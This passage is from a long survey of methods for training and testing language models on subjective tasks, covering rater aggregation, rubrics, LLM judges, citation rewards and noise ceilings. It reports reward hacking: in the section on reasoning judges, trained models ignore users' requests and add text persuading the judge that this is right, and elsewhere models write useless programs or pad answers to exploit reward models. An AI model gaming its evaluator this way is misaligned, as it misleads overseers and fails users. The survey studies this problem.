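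The savings are smaller in practice, because the network needs answers from the separate group for training. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 questions, a five-point scale and the simpler goal of predicting which side people favour. The total number of ratings in that example falls by 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000. They also had the same people answer every question, whereas a developer's raters usually each see a small part of the data.

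The finding is still relevant to preference data. Developers often ask raters how much better one answer is than another, but train the reward model only on which answer was preferred. This may discard the information developers need to learn about individual raters.

### Rewarding honest judgements without an answer key

A developer who pays raters for agreeing with one another encourages them to guess the popular answer instead of reporting their own, and better aggregation can't recover the opinions they never gave. Economists have designed payments that give raters a reason to answer honestly even when nobody can check the answer.

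Peer prediction scores a rater's report as a forecast of another rater's report. Suppose past data show that when one rater calls an essay good, a second rater agrees 70% of the time, and that when the first calls it bad, the second calls it good 40% of the time. Reporting "good" then counts as a 70% forecast that the second rater will say "good", and reporting "bad" counts as a 40% forecast. The penalty is the forecast's squared error. A rater who thinks the essay is good expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying "bad". A rater who thinks it is bad expects 0.24 for honesty and 0.33 for lying.

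Honest rating is a rater's best strategy only if the other raters are honest too. If everyone always says "good", each rater's penalty falls to 0.09, so raters who collude do better than honest ones. Raters could also coordinate without talking, for instance by all favouring the longer essay, and the scheme would then reward them for a shared error.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not need past data. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. People score higher for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of people give an answer and the typical prediction was 20%, the answer scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so they should expect that opinion to be more common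 than the rest of the group predicts.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to set people's payments. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it.

Suppose 100 readers judge a philosophical argument with a subtle flaw. The 65 who miss the flaw call the argument sound and expect 90% of readers to agree. The other 35 see the flaw but realise it is easy to miss, so they expect 75% of readers to call the argument sound. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 85%, but only 65% call it sound. "Flawed" gets 35% of the votes when readers expected about 15% on average, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

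This is one of the few rules that can overturn a shared error, but it needs strong assumptions. Many people must answer honestly, and those who know the right answer must also know that others will miss it. A minority view can also be more popular than expected for reasons other than being right. If 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and the public expects only 3% to believe it, the rule selects the conspiracy theory. If readers underestimate how many people like loosely rhymed poems, the rule will favour those poems without showing that they are better.

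Ai and colleagues adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models. They calculated from many questions how well each model's answer predicts the others' answers, rather than asking the models for predictions. They proved that, in their setting, majority voting gives the correct answer an expected lead at least as large as the surprisingly popular rule does. They attribute this to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves less for the rule to correct.

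However, their main analysis assumes that the models make mistakes independently and do no worse than chance. The rule is meant to correct errors that most respondents share, and Kohli's results suggest that language models share many errors. So the proof doesn't show how well the rule would work when it is most needed. Ai and colleagues also designed a reversed version of the rule and two ways of estimating accuracy weights from agreement alone. These beat majority voting in their experiments, which included preference data.

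### Should the judgements be combined at all?

Methods that look for one right answer treat disagreement as error. If people want different things, as some of the evidence on groups of users suggests, these methods can do harm. In the earlier example, where 84% of people always prefer concise answers and the rest always prefer detailed ones, Dawid–Skene would estimate that the first group is always right and the second always wrong. It would then count the second group's votes for detailed answers as evidence for the concise ones.

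One alternative is to keep the distribution by recording that 84% preferred the concise answer and training a model to predict that percentage. A finer rating scale preserves more of the distribution. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine a policy on abortion and a policy on traffic that each get 60% approval. A finer scale might show that people hold extreme views about abortion and mild ones about traffic, a difference in conflict that can't be seen from the approval rates alone.

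Another option is to model raters separately. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite 2022 work by Davani and colleagues in which models that predicted each annotator's label did better than models trained on majority votes. They also describe "jury learning", by Gordon and colleagues, which lets a developer choose whose judgements to simulate for a particular decision. For example, the jury for a comment that may be abusive could include more people from the group the comment targets.

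These approaches need more data. A group that supplies a tenth of the labels gets a reward model trained on a tenth of the data, unless the groups' models share what they learn. Before building separate models, a developer should ask some of the same people the same questions again to check that their differences are stable.

A developer with a perfect record of everyone's views would still have to decide how to use it. A system that can give different users different answers can follow each person's taste in poems. But if everyone must get the same answer, as with a rule about which requests to refuse, someone has to decide how much each group's view should count.

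## How can judgements be turned into a training reward?

Even a small training run produces far more answers than people can read. In a writing experiment for *RARE* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts at every step for 200 steps, or 51,200 answers in total. The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE spent about six minutes on each. At that speed, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to score the whole run.

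Developers therefore need a substitute for the human judge. They usually use a reward model trained on preference data, but a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Newer methods mostly use LLM judges and give them something to judge against, such as a list of criteria, other answers, or experts' own writing. These methods can make the scores less noisy, but they also introduce new shared errors.

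### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question about how good an answer is with a list of narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, drawn from a reference answer and labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An LLM judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

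r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding it.

Suppose someone asks about a sudden, severe headache, and the rubric has four criteria: the answer should tell them to seek urgent care (essential), list other warning signs (important), use plain language (optional) and avoid false reassurance (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that leaves out only the warning signs scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. Leaving out only the advice to seek urgent care gives 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, which is not much lower, although that omission could be fatal. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle in this way. They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

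Rubrics reduce noise partly because they tell every judge to apply the same standards, and different standards caused most of the disagreement between careful raters of chatbot answers. Adding up many small verdicts also reduces the effect of random mistakes. If a judge makes a random mistake on 10% of yes-or-no questions, a reward between 0 and 1 has a typical error of 0.3 when it is based on one question, and less than 0.1 when it is based on ten equally weighted questions.

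Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They evaluated the model on another 1,000.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
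| A rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. A model trained directly to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%. A rubric has to fit the question. In a related experiment, using one list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", for every prompt did worse than using a separate rubric for each.

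The HealthBench gains may look larger than they are, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and in the main tests. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o mini scores highly would do well even if doctors saw little improvement. The multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond are a more independent check. On these questions, training with rubrics improved scores by up to 7% in relative terms over training with a plain score from 1 to 10, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

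Rubrics can also help on tasks that already have a partial check. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group combined checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions and got better results than with either alone. In mathematics, a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### What rubrics miss

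The reward doesn't reflect any quality the rubric leaves out. It is also too high when the judge accepts an answer too easily, such as one that mentions all ten required points without saying anything useful about them. Checking the answer again doesn't remove these errors.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to published papers, includes a check for missing criteria. The researchers write the rubrics before anyone has seen the agents' work. The scientists who wrote the original papers then each read three anonymous follow-ups and list their weaknesses, and the researchers count how many of these weaknesses the rubric covers. They can add criteria for the rest, which matters because better agents will fail in new ways.

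A criterion can also become useless during training. If all eight answers to a prompt meet it, it adds the same amount to every score, and that amount cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. *RARE* replaces up to three such criteria at a time with new ones, and the judge scores the same answers again. This keeps the rubric informative, but a language model writes the new criteria, so the reward could gradually move away from what people wanted.

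*RubricArmor* (2026) tests whether better rubrics produce better models. The researchers had language models write rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and trained three models on them. Every method of writing rubrics improved on the original models. The paper's new method raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 56% of its original value. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares chatbot answers automatically and adjusts for length, which is useful because padding answers is a common way to exploit a rubric. The new method did only 6.6% better than the strongest rival method, so for this model having a rubric mattered far more than how it was written.

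All of this assumes that the judge checks the answer against the criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict judges' verdicts from the text of the rubric alone, with some success. This may be harmless, because nearly every answer meets some criteria, such as being polite, and few meet others, such as citing a source. But when the researchers reversed either the answer or the criterion, judges often failed to change their verdict. This is more serious, because a model in training would get the same reward whether or not it met such a criterion.

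Human graders make mistakes too. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in April 2026 that its best automatic grader with a single rubric did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. For many developers, the fairer comparison is between an LLM judge with a rubric and the human raters they could afford.

### Comparing answers with fixed references

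A judge may also find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, first collects a small set of reference answers that range from poor to good, and ranks them. During training, an LLM judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's reward is the share of references it beats.

Suppose there are eight reference jokes. New joke A is better than six of them and new joke B is better than four, so a perfect judge would give them rewards of 0.75 and 0.50. If the judge gets 20% of comparisons wrong at random, their average rewards are 0.65 and 0.50. In a single round of judging, A scores higher than B 68% of the time, lower 14% of the time, and the same otherwise. The rewards are still noisy, but one wrong verdict changes a reward by only 0.125.

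The references also limit the damage from some of the judge's consistent errors. If the judge greatly overrates one reference joke, every new joke loses to it, so that reference provides no information but gives no new joke an advantage. Overrating puns would be more serious, because a joke full of puns would have an unfair advantage over every reference without them, and adding more such references wouldn't help.

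The method did clearly better than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the results blind also preferred its answers. This human comparison is the most important evidence, because an LLM judge might prefer the new answers for the same bad reasons as the training judge.

Other methods compare the model's answers with one another. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) shuffles the answers to a prompt into small groups, and a judge with a rubric picks winners to go through to the next round. It repeats the whole tournament several times and adds up the scores, so that one unlucky draw matters less. *ArenaRL* (2026) turns an answer's final rank into a reward:

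r = 1 − rank / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answers and the best one has rank 0. With eight answers, the best gets 1, the next gets 6/7, and the worst gets 0.

These rewards are always equally spaced, however close the answers are in quality, so a group of equally good answers adds only noise to training, as it does with GRPO's normalised scores. The average reward is always one half, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the model is improving. With fixed references, the average rises as the model beats more of them. But once the model beats them all, the reward no longer distinguishes between its answers, and the developer needs better references.

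A win rate also ignores how much an answer wins by. For example, a model might choose between a safe joke that always deserves 5 out of 10 and a risky one that deserves 6 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The risky joke beats the safe one 60% of the time, but its average quality is 3.6. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that when quality varies at random like this, the choice with the highest win rate can have a lower average quality than another choice.

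References that cover the whole range can correct the problem. Suppose six references deserve scores of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The safe joke beats five of them and gets a reward of 0.83, while the risky joke beats either all six or none and averages 0.60. If every reference deserved about 5.5, the risky joke would get the higher reward.

### Expert writing as the standard

All these methods depend on the judge's idea of good writing, and in September 2026 researchers at Meta showed how wrong that idea can be. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. LLM judges then compared the two versions, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writer and judge,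 and the judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

Ordinary rubrics made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote grading criteria for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and smooth prose, and to penalise experts for leaving things out on purpose. This looks like a shared error rather than noise, because random mistakes would have favoured each side about equally. A bad introduction can easily cover every topic in the paper, which is a reason to doubt the judges, although they could in theory have been right.

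Meta's remedy is to assume that the expert's version is better and to correct the grader until it agrees. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect passages by experts, and have a model write alternatives.
2. Have a model write rubrics, and score both versions with them.
3. If the model's version scores higher, revise the instructions for writing rubrics, and repeat until the experts come out ahead.
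4. Train the writer with the new rubrics, then look for weaknesses in its improved writing and start again.

In an early test, the researchers revised the instructions using eight papers and checked the results on five others. At first, the experts' sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's on those five papers. The experts' sections moved ahead in the fourth round of revision and led by 2.76 points after seven rounds.

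The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model gave the rewards, and GPT-5.6 used the learned rubrics to grade the final results on a scale where human writing scores 10.

| What the model wrote | Before training | After training | Best other model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

The trained model scored 9.60 on sections of papers under the least favourable of three learned rubrics. The weak result for Wikipedia may be partly due to the Qwen judge, which the researchers thought was not good enough for this task.

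Human readers made only 38 judgements. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times. These results are very unlikely to be luck, but the researchers may share the tastes they built into the rubrics. The comparison shows that training improved the writing, but it doesn't show that the writing is as good as an expert's, because readers didn't compare it with the human originals. The 38 judgements are too few to support the announcement by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that the work is a solution to "the AI slop problem".

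The method needs little human judgement, because every published passage provides a comparison without anyone having to rate it. But the grader learns to tell experts from models, which isn't the same as telling good writing from bad. Experts may share bad habits, such as the needless jargon of many academic papers, and the corrected rubrics could reward those too. The assumption that the expert's passage is better will also become less safe as models improve. If a model writes a better introduction than the expert, the procedure will treat the grader's correct verdict as a mistake. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a longer paper from October by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), also presents the method, which Meta calls RL-XAR, as a way to make AI research agents communicate better.

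### Learning from citations

For research, developers can base the reward on how often other scientists later cited a paper. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. The researchers trained models to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them, and pick the more cited paper. They call this approach reinforcement learning from community feedback.

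A citation count combines the decisions of many researchers, so it should be less noisy than one reviewer's score. Comparing papers of the same field and age removes the most obvious unfair advantages. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. A prediction counts as right only if the model picks the correct paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

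| What the model predicted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 81.6% on the first test. The improvement on reviewers' scores is the most interesting result, because it suggests the model learned something more general than how citations accumulate. The model's advantage also remained when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or papers on very similar topics.

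A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics, physics and other fields, although its overall gain was about half as large (6.7 points instead of 13.0). Gong and colleagues found less transfer, as their models for management papers did no better than untrained ones in other social sciences. The difference may be partly because the computer science version only had to choose between two papers, while Gong and colleagues' models had to assign journal tiers.

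Citations still measure attention more directly than quality. Researchers cite papers on fashionable topics and often find papers through other people's citations, so their choices aren't independent. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers get few citations at first. In one of their examples, the trained judge correctly picks a paper about a training algorithm over one about making training data. Its reasoning includes the papers' "citation momentum" and how quickly methods for preparing data go out of date. These are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they have little to do with whether the research is sound.

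These errors matter more when the judge's verdicts are used as a reward. Tong and colleagues trained other models to propose follow-up ideas to 4,000 papers. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the citation judge compared all the ideas in a group with each other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three leading language models then voted on whether the trained or original model's ideas had more potential impact. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas 81.5% of the time.

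However, most of this gain didn't depend on citations. When the researchers used the same small judge without any training on citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of comparisons with the original. Citation data therefore supplied only about 8 of the 31 points gained above an even 50%. The rest may come from better ideas, or from learning to present ideas in a way that language models rate highly. The experiment can't show which, because nobody has carried out the proposed research.

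### Judges that reason before scoring

If an LLM judge makes mistakes because it answers too quickly, letting it reason first might help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for a perfect judge. They trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and used the smaller judges' scores as rewards to train other models. They could then use the large judge to check whether those models had really improved.

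Training with judges that didn't reason led to the usual over-optimisation, in which the rewards kept rising while the large judge's scores started to fall. Models trained with a reasoning judge got very high scores from the large judge as well. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters worked better than a non-reasoning one with 14 billion, and longer reasoning helped further. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the large judge did not prevent over-optimisation.

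These differences were hard to predict from the judges' accuracy. On a fixed set of answers, the trained judges agreed with the large judge about equally well whether or not they reasoned. A fixed set contains few of the strange answers that a model produces when it is trained to score well with a particular judge.

Liu and colleagues then read the high-scoring answers. The models had learned not to do what the user asked, and to add text that persuaded the judge that this was the right response. They did this even though the judges' instructions included a rule against manipulative answers. The tactic worked on both the large judge and GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model using it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, and ranked above much stronger models.

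Reasoning made the small judges agree much more closely with the large one, but they also had its blind spot. It reduced the errors particular to each small judge and left the errors that the judges shared. This is some of the clearest evidence that shared error is the bigger obstacle, although the judge treated as perfect was itself a language model. A human judge would probably have noticed at once that the user's request hadn't been answered, but might miss a subtler trick.

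Reasoning judges are also expensive. Liu and colleagues needed as many computers to run the judge as to train the model.

### Training the judge alongside the writer

A model can learn to exploit a judge that never changes, so some developers keep training the judge as the model improves. But the two can then drift away from human taste together. anruigu imagines a model that makes memes and a judge that learns along with it. The judge starts to reward absurdity and random combinations of words, because the model can produce these easily and the judge can score them consistently. Eventually the model makes memes that the judge scores highly but no person finds funny. The suggested remedy is to keep retraining the judge on examples of what people find funny.

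The example is invented, but *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a small experiment on the remedy. It used short programming tasks, where running a program shows whether it works. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model that estimated the result without running the program. When they left the reward model unchanged, the average score it gave rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true score also reached 0.62 at first, then fell to 0.06 as the Qwen model learned to write tiny, useless programs.

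In another run, the researchers updated the reward model 15 times with results from the programs that the language model was currently writing, and the collapse did not happen. The language model reached 86% of the final score of a model whose programs were all run, with about a tenth of the testing. This is a single small experiment, but it suggests that occasionally updating the reward model with real results can prevent most of the damage.

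Training can work less well when an LLM judge replaces running the code, even if the judge has the correct answer. Li and colleagues created practice conversations for training coding models, and ran solutions to check that each task was valid and suitably difficult. Training on these conversations raised a small model's average score from 21.0 to 34.0. When an LLM judge compared the solutions with the correct answer instead of running them, the score rose only to 25.0, losing about two thirds of the gain.

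For essays and philosophical arguments, only people can provide this contact, and their judgements contain shared errors too. A method can still tie the judge to people's recorded choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training a model that writes rubrics and training a judge that applies them, so that each adapts to the other. Both learn to match recorded preferences, and neither is rewarded for agreeing with the writer they will later score. Meta's method has a similar safeguard, because the graders must still prefer the experts' passages after every round.

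However, old preferences contain few examples of whatever the model has just learned to exploit. A developer with a budget for 10,000 human judgements should therefore probably save some for answers the model writes late in training.

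## How can improvement be measured, and have models improved?

A model's reward can rise because the model is exploiting flaws in its judge rather than improving. Developers therefore also test models on human judgements that weren't used in training. Noise in those judgements lowers the best score a model can reach and makes it harder to tell a better model from a worse one.

### The noise ceiling

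Suppose a model picks the better of two answers, and developers mark its choices against human labels. If each label is right with probability q, a judge that is always right will match the labels only a fraction q of the time. This is the noise ceiling. A model that is right with probability t, and makes its mistakes independently of the labellers, will match the labels with probability

tq + (1 − t)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(t − ½)(q − ½).

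| How often the model is right | Score with perfect labels | Score with labels for chatbot answers (q = 0.84) | Score with labels for research proposals (q = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 57% |
| 60% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

With the noisiest labels, only 10 points separate a perfect judge from one that is barely better than a coin toss.

A model can match human labels more often than two people agree with each other, because both people make mistakes. Raters of chatbot answers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a model that matched their labels 75% of the time would still have plenty of room to improve.

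When people rate answers on a scale, a model's score is often its correlation with their ratings, and the ceiling is the square root of the share of variance in those ratings that isn't noise. Epoch AI says the score on LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical critiques, is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling of about 85 implies that about 72% of the variance in the ratings isn't noise (0.85² = 0.72).

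Better labels raise the ceiling. With two independent ratings of that quality per critique instead of one, it would rise from 85 to about 92. Double-checking also helps, as it did with Emery Cooper's first ratings.

The choice of metric can also obscure how well a model tells good critiques from bad ones. Suppose every critique deserves either 0 or 1, and a model sorts them with 80% accuracy. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.17 or 0.83, even though it sorts the critiques the same way. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few of the leading models of 2025 had a lower mean squared error than a program that gave every critique the average score. They prefer to measure whether a model ranks critiques of the same text in the right order, giving more weight to mistakes where the experts saw a bigger difference.

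### How many judgements does a test need?

If a model scores p on n independent comparisons, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on the 92 pairs of research proposals in TASTE, the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, so its standard error is 5.1 points and the interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

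Even that is a little generous, because Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score 60% would have been about even. But Fable 5 was one of the strongest models in general, so its first place is less likely to be luck than this suggests. A larger sample wouldn't fix every problem with the test. One reader of Baig and colleagues' post objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web, so neither had given a considered opinion.

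Comparing two models takes more data, because both scores contain sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two scores near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / δ²

judgements. For a difference of two points (δ = 0.02), that is about 9,800 per model. With only 92 judgements each, the difference would have to be about 21 points.

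Label noise also shrinks the measured difference between models. If one model is right 5 percentage points more often than another, about 1,600 judgements per model would be enough to detect the gap with perfect labels. At q = 0.84, the measured gap shrinks to 3.4 points and the number rises to 3,400. At q = 0.62, the gap is 1.2 points and each model needs about 27,000 judgements, which is more pairs of proposals than anyone can pay safety researchers to judge. The square rule for noisy labels applies here too, and it is harder to get around in testing than in training.

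Testing both models on the same items makes a difference between them easier to detect, because only the items they answer differently can make their scores differ. If the models give different answers on 20% of pairs, about 3,900 pairs are enough to detect a two-point difference.

A benchmark with thousands of labels from a few dozen people is less precise than one with the same number of labels, each from a different person, because one person's judgements tend to be correlated. Suppose 98 raters make 100 judgements each, and the correlation between one person's judgements is just 0.05. Their 9,800 judgements are then as precise as about 1,650 independent ones (9,800 / (1 + 99 × 0.05)).

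### Why matching people cannot show that a model has passed them

All these calculations assume that the model and the labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the labels are right for 84% of pairs, and that in the other 16% the labellers preferred the worse answer because it sounded confident. A perfect judge would score 84%, but a model that had learned to make the same mistakes would score 100%, even though it judged no better than the labellers. A developer who went by the scores would choose that model over the perfect judge.

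Scores below the ceiling are ambiguous too. A model that matches these labels 80% of the time agrees with them more often than two raters agree with each other, but it could be right anywhere from 64% to 96% of the time. If it shares all the raters' mistakes and adds its own, it is right 64% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, it is right about 94% of the time and is a much better judge than they are. Collecting more labels from the same raters would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range.

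Looking at the disagreements is more informative. Emery Cooper went back to the LMCA critiques on which she and the strongest LLM judges differed most. When an expert rereads a critique and changes her mind in the model's favour, the model's rating probably reflects something she missed. The test would be fairer if the expert didn't know which rating was the model's. It still wouldn't reveal errors that the expert and the model share, because they wouldn't disagree about them.

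Another approach is to compare a model's ratings with those a group of experts settles on after discussion. If the model came closer to these than any expert's first ratings did, it would have beaten the experts' first impressions, even though the experts helped decide the final ratings.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which Cooper and colleagues released in August 2026, is the most careful attempt to track progress on questions of this kind. It combines three benchmarks by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

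| Benchmark | Weight | What it compares the model's answers with | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Expert ratings of 1,461 critiques | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | The model's own answers to related questions | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Correct answers to 407 multiple-choice questions | About 100 |

With these weights, the overall ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The missing 9 points are all due to noise in LMCA's ratings. The 85 is estimated from how well the experts agree with one another, and they are close collaborators. If they share some tastes, a perfect judge without those tastes would score below 85.

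DTBench tests decision theory, mainly in situations where your choice is evidence about what others will do. For example, if you play a game against an exact copy of yourself, cooperating is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about how to act in such cases, but questions about what a particular theory recommends have correct answers. According to Epoch AI, guessing gets 40% of the questions right, and a second expert checked every answer. The full dataset has another 130 questions about a model's own attitudes, which the index leaves out.

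Fable 5 gets 98% of DTBench's questions right, so the benchmark can show little further improvement. It is also weak evidence about subjective questions, because experts can check the answers to its questions.

The index measures how well models judge arguments, but not yet how well they write them. LMCA can be adapted to measure writing. One model writes a new critique of a text, and a second model rates it after seeing existing critiques of the same text with their expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues say these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add this test to the index.

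### Testing consistency without human labels

ACCoRD asks a model related questions in separate conversations and checks whether its answers are consistent. This avoids the noise ceiling because people don't have to supply the right answers. For example, a model might give a 40% probability that moral facts exist, and a 50% probability that moral facts exist and people can know them. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more probable. At least one of the probabilities must be wrong, and we can tell this without settling whether moral facts exist.

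A single rule like this is easy to satisfy, because a model that answered 50% to everything would never break it. But the same model would break the rule that the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B" must equal the probability of A. ACCoRD therefore uses 18 types of constraint, some on probabilities and some on the order of a model's preferences. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints, and automated checks filtered them. The index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved, so the test still needs some human work.

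*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model uses a concept the same way when it writes an answer and when it later evaluates one.

Consistency tests are good at finding random noise in a model's own judgements, because answers that vary from one conversation to the next will often contradict each other. They also catch some systematic mistakes, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a vague one. But they can't catch an error the model makes consistently. A model that believed an elaborate conspiracy theory, and drew every conclusion that follows from it, could get full marks. A high score is therefore only a minimum requirement for good judgement. Cooper and colleagues similarly treat a low score as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning.

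### How quickly have the scores risen?

Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1, about 17 points below the ceiling. If Opus 5 is nearly perfect on DTBench, as Fable 5 is, most of that gap must come from LMCA and ACCoRD. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing.

The earlier LMCA paper shows the improvement on one fixed set of critiques. It gave models the same simple prompt and measured how often they ranked two critiques in the wrong order, weighted by the size of the difference. The OpenAI models improved with almost every release:

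| Judge | Date of version | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | – | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so neighbouring models are hard to tell apart, but the overall fall is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 was hardly better than random, and less than two years later GPT-5 had cut the error by more than half.

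GPT-5 still fell short of the experts in the test on 52 critiques. On larger sets of 103 to 209 critiques, three other experts' ratings were also closer to Emery Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

Some of the improvement could come from recognising style. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they wrote themselves are nearly always strong. A judge could therefore do well by guessing who wrote each critique. Newer models may simply have become better at spotting empty, fluent prose, although that is a useful skill.

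The gains don't seem to come just from longer reasoning. In 2025, turning on "thinking" mode lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that models had learned to reason on mathematics and code, and that this skill transferred poorly. By 2026, reasoning gave Claude Opus 4.8 a clearer advantage on LMCA, so the skill may have started to transfer.

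Conceptual judgement has improved at about the same time as other abilities. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That trend is also linear. The two indices use different scales, so their slopes can't show which ability is improving faster. The indices also don't always rank models the same way. For instance, Fable 5 beats Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but scored lower on the CRI.

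### The case for broad progress

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (December 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that these trends are typical. He says that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and that the same training methods work on them but take longer. In his view, research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but are probably still improving fast.

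If the noise is random, the theory of noisy labels predicts that training takes longer but still works. That conclusion doesn't follow if the labels share errors, so the argument depends on how well the examples measure real quality.

Todd's first example is the LMCA dataset. Based on the trend since 2023, Todd expects models to match human experts on it in the first half of 2028. In August 2026, the dataset's makers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later. The two forecasts may be compatible, because scores usually flatten before they reach the ceiling.

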